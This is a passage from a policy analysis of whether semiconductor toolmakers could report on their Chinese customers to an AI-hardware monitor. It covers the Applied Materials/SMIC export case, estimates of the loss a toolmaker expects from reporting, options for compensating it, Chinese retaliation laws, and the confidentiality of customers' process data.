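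On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC these machines. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied sought licences but also sped up a plan it had been discussing since the spring. Its Gloucester plant would partly build the modules and ship them to South Korea with the remaining parts. A subsidiary there would finish and test them, then send them to China. Applied set up this "dual-build" process for SMIC alone and kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester.

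The reasons appear in BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which quotes the company's emails. Losing the ion implanter business would have cost Applied $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and losing all its sales to SMIC would have cost more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021 a manager wrote that SMIC had several of Applied's competitors "knocking on their door" with offers to deliver immediately. Applied knew that foreign rivals could make most of what it sold to SMIC and expected that a customer who switched would not come back.

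Applied's trade compliance staff had convinced themselves that the Korean route was legal, reasoning that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed their checklist. Applied shipped 54 machines this way between March 2021 and June 2022. BIS counted these and two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, as 56 violations involving equipment worth $126.25 million.

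Applied admitted the conduct and in February 2026 agreed to pay $252.5 million, the second-highest penalty BIS has imposed. It must also audit its exports to China for two years. BIS can impose a three-year export ban if the company fails to pay or complete the audits. The staff and executives responsible no longer work there, according to BIS (2026), and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action. Legal interpretations of the case differ slightly. The order treats the Korean plan as a misunderstanding of the rules, while Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) interprets the same events as BIS finding evidence of active evasion.

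In either reading, fear of losing one customer led a large company with an experienced compliance department to rearrange its production and adopt the legal theory it needed. The emails are better evidence of that fear than a forecast to investors or testimony to Congress, because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them (though BIS chose which ones to quote). Yet Applied quickly pulled its engineers out of Chinese fabs in October 2022. It may have acted differently then because the order was public and clear, and its main American competitors had to obey it too.

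The case is also weak evidence that reporting alone need not drive a customer away. Between 2020 and 2022 Applied filed more than 100 licence applications for shipments to SMIC, and in each it told the US government something about what SMIC was buying. SMIC kept ordering and pressed Applied to ship faster, because a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of its Beijing plant. But SMIC tolerated those disclosures in order to get machines, and it would get nothing in return for a report to a monitor about machines it already owns.

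### Where the customers would go

Applied was right to worry about substitutes. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the BIS lists replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones. They also seem to have bought more from the foreign suppliers they already had. Those suppliers' revenue rose after the listings, most clearly in countries allied with the United States.

A model from ITIF, a Washington think tank, suggests a similar split. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion of that, firms in the European Union $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the model covers the whole chip industry and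 ITIF wants fewer export controls. Still, South Korea, Japan and the EU are home to most of the big packaging toolmakers. In the short run, a bonder maker that reports on its customers probably risks losing more sales to a foreign rival outside China that doesn't report than to a Chinese one.

This could change within the lifetime of an agreement. Bernstein estimates that Chinese firms already make more than a quarter of tool sales in China, and each order they win helps pay for a better next model. A customer that spends two years helping a Chinese supplier perfect its bonder is less likely to return to Besi than one that switches to Hanmi.

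A toolmaker's losses also depend on the type of machine. Besi delivers an ordinary bonder within about 4 to 12 weeks of the order, so an offended customer could presumably have a competitor's machine running within a few months. Besi's most advanced bonders, which join copper directly to copper, cost €2 million to €3.5 million each and take six to nine months to deliver, and few firms can make them. Customers also tend to fill a plant with one supplier's machines and train their operators on those. An offended customer would therefore stop buying new machines well before it stopped ordering parts and repairs for the old ones.

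### Putting a figure on the loss

A toolmaker's expected loss from reporting on a customer is the profit at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it:

expected loss = annual sales × margin × years × chance that the customer learns of the report × share of its business then lost

Margin here means the share of each dollar of sales left after subtracting the costs the toolmaker would not have without the sale. The number of years is how long the customer stays away.

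Suppose the toolmaker's margin is 45%, and a customer has a 40% chance of finding out about the report and would then withdraw 60% of its business for five years. The expected loss is about $70 million on Applied's ion implanter sales to SMIC, taken as $130 million a year. It is $540 million on sales of $1 billion a year, roughly the whole of SMIC's business.

The margin is the easiest of the four to check. In 2025, Besi kept 63.3% of its revenue after the cost of making its products (its gross margin) and 29.3% after also paying for research and administration (its operating margin). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a gross margin of 52.8%. The right figure for a lost customer lies between the gross and operating margins, because a toolmaker can cut its overheads over five years but not immediately.

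Nobody has measured the chance of discovery or the share of business lost after it, because no toolmaker has yet reported to such a monitor. Both also depend on the design of the scheme. If an agreement openly requires reports, the customer will know about them, and the loss depends on whether it minds enough to leave. A secret report on a country outside the agreement may never be discovered, but a customer that learns of it could well leave altogether.

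| Case | Annual sales | Chance customer learns | Share then lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion implanters for SMIC | $130 million | 40% | 60% | $70 million |
| All SMIC business | $1 billion | 40% | 60% | $540 million |
| Ion implanters, open reporting under a treaty | $130 million | 100% | 10% | $29 million |
| Ion implanters, secret reporting | $130 million | 40% | 100% | $117 million |
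| Besi's sales in China | €166 million | 40% | 60% | €90 million |

All five rows use the 45% margin and five years. If the chance of discovery and the share lost could each be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the figure in the first row could be anywhere from $12 million to $187 million. A toolmaker and a finance ministry could therefore use the same accounts in good faith and reach figures more than $150 million apart. The formula is more useful for identifying which assumption they disagree about than for settling the amount.

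The estimate also doesn't discount payments lost in later years. Doing so at 8% a year would bring the first row down to about $56 million. It also leaves out two factors that would raise it, the spread of distrust to other customers and trouble for the toolmaker's own operations in China. Besi has a factory there and pays about 12% of its costs in renminbi.

### When a fine would be enough

A government could threaten to fine a toolmaker that fails to report, instead of paying it to do so. A firm that weighs only the money will report if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is larger than the loss it expects from reporting. If the fine were $252.5 million, the penalty that Applied paid, a firm expecting the $70 million loss would report once the chance of detection passed about 28%. A firm expecting the $540 million loss would not report even if detection were certain, because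 losing the customer would cost it more than the fine.

The second result depends on the fine being a fixed sum, and a fine that grows with the concealed sales would be a better design. The law capped Applied's penalty at twice the value of the transactions. Suppose a reporting law similarly fined a firm twice the yearly sales it had concealed. On the assumptions above, the expected loss is 0.54 times yearly sales, so the expected fine would exceed that loss at any detection rate above 27%, whether the firm sells $130 million or $1 billion.

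A monitor would probably catch more than a quarter of omitted sales by checking customs records, but it almost certainly wouldn't catch that share of omissions about what engineers see on service visits. Delay weakens the threat further. Applied settled more than three years after its last attempted shipment, and after that long, some of the managers who gain from keeping a customer will have left their jobs.

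The government can combine payment with a penalty. If it paid Applied $35 million towards the $70 million loss, the $252.5 million fine would be enough at a detection rate of 14%. For the larger loss, the government would have to pay about $288 million before the fixed fine could work at all.

Export bans are a heavier threat than fines. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue outside the United States, so losing its export privileges for three years would severely damage the company. It would also hurt American chipmaking and help Applied's foreign rivals, which is presumably part of why BIS suspended the ban. Toolmakers can see this too, so they may doubt that a ban would be enforced.

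### Whether the law already compensates toolmakers

US law gives toolmakers little basis for claiming compensation for lost sales. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts have generally held that a company does not own the chance to make future sales. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an importer whose permits to bring in rifles the government had revoked, even though the company had already signed contracts to buy the rifles. Courts would likewise reject a claim by an American toolmaker that lost Chinese sales because of a lawful export rule or a lawful duty to report.

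Dutch law appears more generous. Since 2024 the general statute on administrative law has let people claim compensation for damage from lawful government decisions. The claimant must show that the damage goes beyond normal business risk and affects it much more heavily than others. ASML or Besi could file such a claim if refused an export licence, but the state's lawyers would argue that the refusal was a normal business risk, since toolmakers have known since 2022 that governments might restrict their sales to China. A claim over a reporting requirement would be harder still, because the government's order would cause the loss only indirectly, through the customer's decision to leave.

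A scheme that means to compensate toolmakers will therefore have to say so in its own law and set its own rules of proof.

### Who pays, and for what

The total for packaging tools need not be large. TechInsights, a research firm that Besi cites, put the world market for assembly equipment at about $5.1 billion in 2025, or 4% of all spending on chipmaking equipment. If China buys a third of it, the same assumptions give an expected loss of about $900 million over five years for the whole industry. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those sales already go to Chinese toolmakers and much of the equipment has nothing to do with AI, although the estimate leaves out some inspection tools. Governments could share the cost. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply and has paid factories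 to close.

Checking claims will be the harder part. ASML's share of sales from China was already falling steeply without any reporting duty, so a fund that covered everything below the 2024 peak would pay for losses caused by other policies. The sound method is to compare firms that a rule affects with similar firms that it doesn't, as Crosignani and colleagues did. With only about ten big packaging toolmakers in the world, that comparison would be unreliable, and if all of them had to report, there would be no unaffected firms to compare them with.

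The staff, software and legal review needed for reporting are the simplest costs to reimburse. US law already requires government agencies to reimburse phone and internet companies for finding and handing over customers' records, and Dutch telecoms law has a similar rule. But a toolmaker could pad its bill by charging the monitor for export compliance staff it already employs. When Congress offered in 2020 to reimburse small American phone companies for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, the companies asked for $5.6 billion, about three times the money available. Officials checked the claims and still accepted nearly $5 billion. A flat fee for each machine reported would prevent most padding, but it would not help a toolmaker whose main worry is losing SMIC as a customer.

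Insurance would address that worry by paying out if a customer learned of a report and took its orders elsewhere. On the figures in the table's first row, a fair premium would be about $14 million a year, which the toolmaker, its government or the monitor could pay. Private insurers would probably not offer the policy, because Chinese customers might drop all reporting toolmakers in the same month, so a state would have to back it. Export credit agencies already insure exporters against some political risks, such as a government cancelling a licence, but they cover signed contracts, and a toolmaker's main loss would be orders that the customer never places.

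A toolmaker's losses are easy to exaggerate. It could blame the monitor for losing a customer who left over price, or become careless about secrecy once it was insured. Estimates also depend on the baseline. After China put retaliatory tariffs on US crops in 2018, the American government paid farmers about $23 billion over two rounds. In the second round, it measured their losses against a longer run of past exports, which raised the estimates. An insurer of toolmakers should fix the baseline before the scheme starts and pay only part of each loss, so that the firm still tries to keep its customer.

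With a purchase guarantee, the government promises to buy machines that a customer cancels, or to find another buyer. The grain embargo of 1980 is a good precedent. The United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, took over many of the exporters' contracts and bought grain to support the price. Grain stores well and anyone can use it, but a government has no use for a bonder, so it would have to steer the machine to a chipmaker that it subsidises. Crosignani and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that export controls may need to be paired with policies to raise demand at home. They cite the CHIPS Act of 2022, which authorised $280 billion for research and manufacturing, but note that chip plants take years to build. A toolmaker could abuse a guarantee by offering the government its slow-selling models or by counting doubtful orders as cancellations. The guarantee would cost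 little when demand is strong, because the toolmaker could resell the machine without help. It would cost the most in a slump like the one that held back Besi's sales to carmakers and phone makers in 2025.

Tax credits are politically easier, and the United States already gives one for investment in plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Taxpayers in the toolmaker's home country would bear the cost, even if the agreement benefited everyone. Credits for investment or research are also poorly suited to compensation, because they reward a company for spending regardless of how much it sells in China, and firms can relabel ordinary spending to qualify. A credit may also be too small. Besi's expected loss of €90 million over five years is €18 million a year, and its income tax bill for 2025, across all countries, was €22.3 million. Besi could not collect enough unless the Dutch government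 paid out credits in cash, and EU rules on state aid limit how much a member state can favour one company.

Market access might be worth more than any of these. A government or treaty body would let toolmakers that report well sell machines it would otherwise block. At a 45% margin, permission to sell an extra $130 million of equipment a year brings in about $58 million of annual profit, so fourteen or fifteen months of sales would cover the $70 million loss. Nobody would have to pay the toolmakers cash compensation, but the sales would add chipmaking capacity in the buyer's country, which an agreement on AI hardware is meant to limit. The permission would therefore have to be restricted to machines in plants that the monitor can watch. Toolmakers would have an incentive to exaggerate how much access they need, and to leave out of their reports anything that might end it.

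BIS has tried a version of this with buyers. From 2007 it let approved plants in China receive controlled equipment without separate licences if they accepted on-site reviews. Samsung and SK Hynix relied on these approvals for their Chinese memory fabs until BIS withdrew them at the end of 2025 and moved the companies to yearly permissions. A toolmaker would weigh that withdrawal before risking its customers' trust for the same kind of promise. Besi has less reason than most toolmakers to accept such a bargain, because it says trade restrictions had not cost it any sales by the end of 2025.

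## Chinese law and retaliation against firms that pass on information

A toolmaker that reports on its Chinese customers risks losing their orders. Chinese authorities can also shut it out of the whole market, inspect its offices and prosecute its staff, and customers can sue it in Chinese courts. China designed most of these powers to use against foreign firms that stop dealing with Chinese companies. Some also apply to a firm that keeps selling but passes on what it learns, and in October 2025 the government used one of them against a company known for revealing how Chinese chips are made.

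### The listing of TechInsights

The Canadian firm TechInsights takes electronic products apart to find out who made the chips inside and how. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025), it had played a key role since 2023 in uncovering Huawei's technical secrets and reliance on foreign chips. On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) put TechInsights and nine subsidiaries on the Unreliable Entity List, which bars foreign firms from some or all dealings with China. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry on the listing gives no removal date.

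TechInsights may no longer trade with China or make new investments there. Nobody in China may do business with it, and a summary by the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau specifically lists sending it data or sensitive information as prohibited.

MOFCOM gave the same explanation for TechInsights and other firms it listed that day, including the anti-drone company Dedrone by Axon. It accused them of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies, but did not specify which of these TechInsights had done. The press linked the listing to Huawei. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) noted that TechInsights had just published an analysis of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's latest AI chip.

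Both explanations could be true, since governments can use such analyses to decide what to restrict next. Neither involves a refusal to sell. The list's founding rules, *不可靠实体清单规定*, give two separate grounds for a listing. One is breaking off normal dealings with a Chinese company, or discriminating against it, in a way that seriously harms it. The other is endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. A toolmaker that reports on a packaging plant could meet the second condition while still making all its deliveries.

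TechInsights is an imperfect comparison. It sells its findings, whereas a monitor would keep a toolmaker's reports confidential. But a toolmaker's information would come from inside a customer's plant, which the Chinese government would probably consider worse than taking apart a finished product.

China also needs toolmakers more than it needs TechInsights. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA pulled their engineers out of advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, and none of the three companies was on the list at the end of 2025. Banning them would have hurt the Chinese fabs that still bought their machines. Packaging toolmakers have less of this protection because they are easier to replace.

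### Decree 834 and supply-chain information

In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published two decrees that widened these powers. Premier Li Qiang signed Decree 834, on supply-chain security, on 31 March, and it took effect on publication on 7 April. He signed Decree 835, on foreign laws that reach into China, on 7 April, and it took effect on publication on 13 April. (Some law firms' summaries give the second decree's signing date as the day it took effect.)

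Article 13 of Decree 834, as translated by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, lets authorities act against anyone who collects information about supply chains inside China in breach of other Chinese laws or rules. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes the article more broadly, as a ban on unauthorised investigations. A toolmaker has to check the other laws and rules to learn what it may collect. Fangda, another Chinese law firm, lists the Data Security Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the State Secrets Law among them.

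Fangda also warns that companies will need to reassess the legal risks of checking who uses their products and for what. Toolmakers already make these checks when they apply for American export licences, so the article could cause them trouble even without an AI agreement.

Article 15 mainly covers foreign firms that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese companies or discriminate against them. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* also includes "other conduct" that causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. Zhong Lun's translation omits those words, but Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) also identifies two separate grounds for an investigation. If that reading is right, a report that leads a foreign government to cut off a plant's equipment could count as harm, even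 if the toolmaker never stops supplying the plant.

The penalties include bans on trade, investment and dealings with Chinese companies, and the loss of staff's right to work in China. In June 2026 MOFCOM published procedures for these investigations. According to CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on trade controls, Chinese companies may ask the ministry to open an investigation, and officials may make inquiries abroad. A Chinese bonder maker that wanted Besi's customers could therefore ask the ministry to investigate Besi.

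### Decree 835 and orders not to comply

Decree 835 applies when a foreign state exercises what China considers improper jurisdiction over conduct outside that state's borders. The Ministry of Justice, with other agencies, decides whether the jurisdiction is improper. Under Article 6 (Xinhua, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial*, 2026), they consider whether the foreign state's measure violates international law, whether the conduct is properly connected to that state, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. They may also consider "other factors", so a toolmaker can't easily predict the decision.

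Once the ministry has found a measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help someone else do so. 郑, 应 and colleagues (2026), in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, read this ban as covering people outside China as well as inside it. A Dutch employee who files a report from Besi's head office could therefore break Chinese law without visiting China.

The later articles give Chinese authorities and customers several ways to respond:

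| Power | What could happen to a toolmaker |
|---|---|
| Inspection (Article 12) | Officials visit its premises and copy its files |
| Prohibition order (Article 13) | The Ministry of Justice orders it to stop complying with the foreign measure |
| Malicious Entity List (Article 8) | China freezes its assets there, fines it, or bans it from trading or receiving data |
| Private lawsuit (Article 14) | A Chinese customer sues it for damages and asks the court to stop the reports |
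| Criminal liability (Article 18) | Prosecutors charge it or its staff if the conduct is a crime under other Chinese laws |

These powers appear in the full translation in CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026). The inspection power alone makes it hard to keep reporting secret, since officials could find the reports on a subsidiary's computers.

The Malicious Entity List covers foreign firms that "promote" an improper measure as well as those that take part in it. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) suggests that promoting a measure could include lobbying for it. A toolmaker that helped its government design a monitoring scheme against China might therefore risk being listed before it had reported on anyone. This gives firms a good reason to stay out of public discussions of such schemes, even if they talk to officials privately.

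Only Chinese citizens and organisations can ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with a measure it has found improper. The law firm Debevoise thinks this includes the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms. If so, Besi's Chinese subsidiary could apply for itself, but its Dutch parent could not. Another law firm, CMS, writes in *State Council Decree 835* that no public precedent shows how the ministry would handle an application.

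### The Data Security Law

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since 2021, is the Chinese rule that most directly addresses handing records to a foreign government. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without Chinese approval. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

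Fangda advises companies not to share original supply-chain data or core technical data with foreign authorities unless China approves. A toolmaker's service records could easily contain both. Other data rules apply even when no foreign government is involved. If regulators classify a record as "important data", a company may need a security assessment before sending it abroad, including to its own head office.

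### How often China has used these powers

MOFCOM added 67 names to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, which concludes that enforcement has gone from dormant to highly active. Debevoise, another law firm, wrote in the same month that China has used the list and its main anti-sanctions law relatively rarely. Both views are reasonable, because 67 is a sharp rise but a tiny share of the foreign firms that trade with China. Many of those listed were also American defence companies with little Chinese business to lose.

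The leading private lawsuit, in the Nanjing Maritime Court, also did not concern passing on information. It ended in 2024 with a settlement of 99.7 million yuan, about $14 million, according to Morgan Lewis. Zhong Lun describes a recent Nanjing case, apparently the same one, in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign firm that had stopped paying because of sanctions. A customer suing over a report would find it harder to show its losses, because it might have to prove that the report caused a government to refuse a licence, and governments rarely explain what persuaded them.

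On 2 May 2026 MOFCOM issued its first formal blocking order, which told Chinese citizens and companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. Reed Smith reports that MOFCOM said the order did not affect China's international obligations. MOFCOM issued it under its 2021 blocking rules (*阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法*), which cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. A duty on Besi to report where its bonders are would not normally stop such trade, so these rules are a smaller threat to a toolmaker than Decree 835.

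The first two uses of Decree 835 are closer to what a toolmaker might face. On 15 May and 19 August 2026 the Ministry of Justice ruled against European Union requests for information about two Chinese companies, Nuctech and JD.com. The EU was investigating whether foreign subsidies had given them an unfair advantage. CMS reports that, in its August announcement, the ministry did not dispute the EU's right to investigate JD.com. It objected to requests for what its spokesperson called extensive and unnecessary information about operations in China, but did not specify which requests went too far.

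CMS warns that the announcement may also affect suppliers whom investigators ask for information. Toolmakers are suppliers, and a monitor would want to know about their customers' operations in China. By late August the Ministry of Justice had not publicly issued a prohibition order or put anyone on the Malicious Entity List. But it used the decree twice against requests for information within five months of publication, which suggests that toolmakers should take the decree seriously.

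### China's case against foreign measures

Chinese officials present these laws as a defence against governments that try to regulate China from abroad. MOFCOM accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to damage Chinese companies. China Daily (2026) argues that such measures violate two principles of international law, the equality of states and non-interference in their internal affairs. China also objects to sanctions that the United Nations has not authorised.

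Other governments partly share this complaint. The EU has had its own blocking law since 1996, and the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act largely on these grounds. The Chinese Ministry of Justice says it borrowed from foreign practice when it designed its prohibition orders.

The argument is strongest when a government tries to control conduct that has little connection to its territory or citizens. The United States would have a weak case for ordering a Singaporean company to report on a Chinese plant merely because the company's machines contained American technology. The Netherlands would have a much better claim to records that Besi keeps at its Dutch head office, since governments routinely require companies on their territory to hand over business records, even when they concern foreigners.

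China's position is also less purely defensive than its officials suggest, because in Article 4 of Decree 835 it claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection to China, without defining the term. But the same article allows overlapping claims to be settled through treaties or consultations, which the designers of an AI agreement could use.

### One service report, three recipients

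Suppose an engineer at Besi's Chinese subsidiary visits a packaging plant to repair a die bonder. Besi sold the plant twelve bonders, but the engineer sees only ten, and a technician says the other two went to a building across town. The engineer saves a report on the subsidiary's server in China and sends a copy to Besi in the Netherlands.

An engineer who writes down what a repair requires is doing ordinary work, but if Besi has told the engineer to count the other machines for a monitor, the visit starts to look like an investigation, which may need a permit. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and fined it $1.5 million under the Statistics Law, reportedly over supply-chain checks related to Xinjiang. Police also detained five of its Chinese employees.

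The engineer might also write down a state secret without realising it, for instance if the plant packages chips for the army. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells. He said he had thought the database was commercial information. An engineer who reads about such cases may prefer to leave the missing bonders out.

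The risk then depends on who receives the report:

| Chinese rule | Foreign government | Monitor China has not accepted | Monitor China has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Subsidiary needs Chinese approval | Unclear whether the monitor is a law-enforcement body | China can give approval under the treaty |
| Decree 834, Article 13 | Applies if collecting the facts broke another law | Same | Little risk if Chinese law permits the collection |
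| Decree 834, Article 15 | Possible if officials see harm to supply chains | Same | Unlikely for a report the treaty requires |
| Decree 835 | Applies if China finds the reporting duty improper | Can apply to the national law behind the duty | Should not apply within the treaty's terms |
| Unreliable Entity List | Possible | Possible | Unlikely unless the report exceeds the treaty |

If the report goes to a foreign government, Besi might try to avoid Article 36 by having its Dutch head office send the copy. The article covers people in China and data stored there, and Besi could argue that the head office and its copy are both outside China. But the original is still on a Chinese server, and officials could see sending the copy from the Netherlands as evasion. The plant could also sue the subsidiary, whose factory in China a court could seize.

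Sending the report to an international monitor would give Besi only limited protection. The monitor may not count as a foreign law-enforcement body, and Decree 835 covers measures by foreign states, not international organisations. But a Dutch law would probably require Besi to report, and China could find that law improper. Article 14 of Decree 834 also lets China investigate discriminatory restrictions by international organisations and respond with countermeasures. If the United States and its allies ran the monitor without China, Beijing would have little reason to treat it differently from a foreign government.

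China's acceptance of the monitor would do much more to protect firms. The Ministry of Justice could hardly call a report improper if China had agreed to it in a treaty. The 2021 blocking rules expressly exclude foreign measures provided for in a treaty with China. Decree 835 has no equally clear exclusion, so the agreement would have to include one.

### Ways to report without breaking Chinese law

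The simplest choice is to use only records that toolmakers already hold outside China, such as sales contracts, serial numbers and delivery addresses. The toolmaker's own government can order it to hand these over, and nobody in China has to collect or send anything. In the example, the monitor would learn that Besi had delivered twelve bonders to the plant, but not that two had since moved. Customers could also respond by buying through local distributors, and the toolmaker would then no longer know the final address.

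Keeping the records abroad protects the engineer better than it protects the company. China could still cut TechInsights off from the Chinese market, even though the firm is based in Canada. But for a country that has not accepted monitoring, keeping the records abroad is probably the best choice, because it avoids asking local staff to take risks that their employer can't protect them from.

Toolmakers could instead send their reports through a Chinese authority, which would check them for state secrets and pass them to the monitor. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, plant operators report to a national authority, which reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency sends inspectors to check. With Chinese approval in advance, engineers could report the two missing bonders openly.

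The authority belongs to the government the monitor is checking, so it could delay the report, remove the new address or tell the plant to bring the bonders back before an inspection. The toolmaker should therefore send the monitor a numbered notice of each report directly, without the report's contents, so that the monitor can tell when a report fails to arrive. The monitor should also compare the reports with sales records from outside China. Neither check would reveal an observation that an engineer was too frightened to write down.

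American audit regulators have tried both a weak and a strong version of this arrangement. In 2013 they agreed to request the records of Chinese audit firms through Chinese authorities, but later complained that they could not get enough of them in time. After Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, the two sides made a new agreement in August 2022 that let the Americans choose which firms to inspect and see complete audit files. More than 30 of their staff spent nine weeks inspecting in Hong Kong, and in December the regulators announced that they had full access for the first time. China can evidently authorise sensitive disclosures when refusing would harm it enough. An AI agreement would need the right to choose which records to see and a comparable penalty for obstruction.

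A treaty clause authorising disclosure would give toolmakers the firmest protection. The clause should list the facts they may report and the body that may receive them, and state that a report within those limits breaks no Chinese law on data, espionage or foreign jurisdiction. It should also forbid China to blacklist a toolmaker for filing such a report. China would have to change its own laws or issue a general approval before the first reports were due, because an engineer under police investigation can't rely on a diplomatic promise.

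A clause protecting engineers could fail if it had an exception for state secrets, which China would almost certainly demand. If officials could classify a plant after a report had revealed something embarrassing, engineers would be no safer than without the clause. The treaty could require China to declare secret areas in advance and let the monitor challenge the list, though a long list would leave many places to hide undeclared bonders.

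China could also withdraw from the agreement, and the monitor would still hold old reports with enough detail about dates and visits to identify who wrote them. The clause should continue to protect past reports after a withdrawal, and toolmakers should leave engineers' names out of the copies they send. Even then, Chinese engineers would have to trust their government to honour the clause after it had left the treaty.

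## Keeping customers' process data out of reports

A treaty could make it legal for engineers in China to report on their customers, but chipmakers in other countries would object to the reports too. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three biggest makers of HBM, compete partly on how well they stack memory chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, packages processors for most of the companies that design AI chips. None of them wants its suppliers telling an international body how its plants work. TSMC has a particular reason to worry because, if China joined the agreement, Chinese officials would help run the body that received information about Taiwanese factories.

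Much of this objection concerns process data, and a monitor can usually do without it.

### What process data reveals to a rival

A die bonder's settings include how hot it makes each die, how hard and how long it presses, and how it corrects small alignment errors. A memory maker finds a good combination through trial and error, which ruins many stacks. A rival with a similar machine can skip much of that work if it obtains the settings.

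*S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* reports South Korean prosecutors' allegation that a Samsung researcher who was leaving for CXMT copied out hundreds of steps of Samsung's memory process by hand. His notes allegedly covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to improve the yield, and prosecutors say CXMT used them to reconstruct the process. They also say CXMT obtained SK Hynix technology through a supplier. The companies declined to comment. The allegations explain why a memory maker would worry about both the contents of a toolmaker's files and leaks through the toolmaker itself.

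Yields are sensitive for a different reason. A processor designer that knew its memory supplier's yield could estimate what each stack cost to make and bargain the price down, and a rival would learn whether it was ahead or behind. Small differences in how reliably the dies join have a large effect on yield. If each die in a twelve-high stack has a 99% chance of joining properly, about 89% of the stacks work (0.99 to the twelfth power). At 97%, only about 69% work.

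Governments also protect this information by law. Taiwan prosecutes some thefts of chip secrets under its National Security Act, and South Korea has a special law to protect industrial technology. An engineer who sent process data abroad from either place could therefore face prison, much as one in China could.

### Who owns the data a machine produces

Trade secret law protects a machine's readings if they are secret, if they have commercial value because they are secret, and if their holder takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. This test comes from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property. In most countries nobody owns the readings the way somebody owns the machine. The law instead protects whoever lawfully controls them, and companies mostly settle who that is by contract.

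The toolmaker and the customer share control of a bonder's data. The toolmaker writes the software and usually supplies starting settings, which the customer adjusts over months of production. The toolmaker would normally claim the fault codes and the readings that show wear, while the customer would claim its adjusted settings and yields. The count of dies the machine has placed is harder to assign, because the toolmaker needs it to plan maintenance and it is also an exact record of the plant's output.

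The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes furthest in settling this by law. It gives the user of a connected machine a right to the data the machine generates, and the manufacturer may use non-personal data only if its contract with the user allows it. A chipmaker in Dresden can therefore object if a toolmaker puts readings from the chipmaker's bonders to a new use. The act does not protect a plant in China or South Korea, which has to rely on its contract and local law.

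Sales records differ from customers' process data because the toolmaker creates them itself and needs nobody's permission to keep them, though it may have promised not to reveal them.

### What the contracts allow

Toolmakers and chipmakers usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they discuss a machine, and the sale contract adds further terms. Many fabs also forbid visiting engineers to bring in phones or carry data out. Toolmakers also tell investors that they protect customers' secrets. In 2010, just after prosecutors charged some of its staff with leaking a customer's secrets, Applied Materials had to tell the US securities regulator that it "has strict policies in place to protect the intellectual property of its customers", according to Olsen (2010), in *SKorean, US firms embroiled in chip espionage case*.

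A typical confidentiality agreement lets the toolmaker use what it learns only for the job at hand. It doesn't cover facts that are already public or that the toolmaker worked out independently. It also lets the toolmaker disclose information when the law requires it, usually provided the toolmaker warns the customer first, gives the customer time to object in court and reveals no more than it must.

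That exception helps a monitoring scheme, but each part of it can cause problems. It doesn't cover voluntary reports, since no law requires them. Under a contract governed by Chinese law, a Dutch statute might not count as "the law". The toolmaker must warn the customer, so it can't report secretly unless the statute forbids the warning and the courts that hear the customer's complaint accept that. If the statute requires "relevant information", the toolmaker can't tell how little it may lawfully reveal.

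A short statutory list of fields would solve the last problem and make the first two easier. The toolmaker could show each customer the list at the sale, and new contracts could name the monitor as a permitted recipient. Old contracts would remain a problem, because packaging tools stay in use for many years and the customer has no reason to reopen the terms.

### How Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit came to be fined

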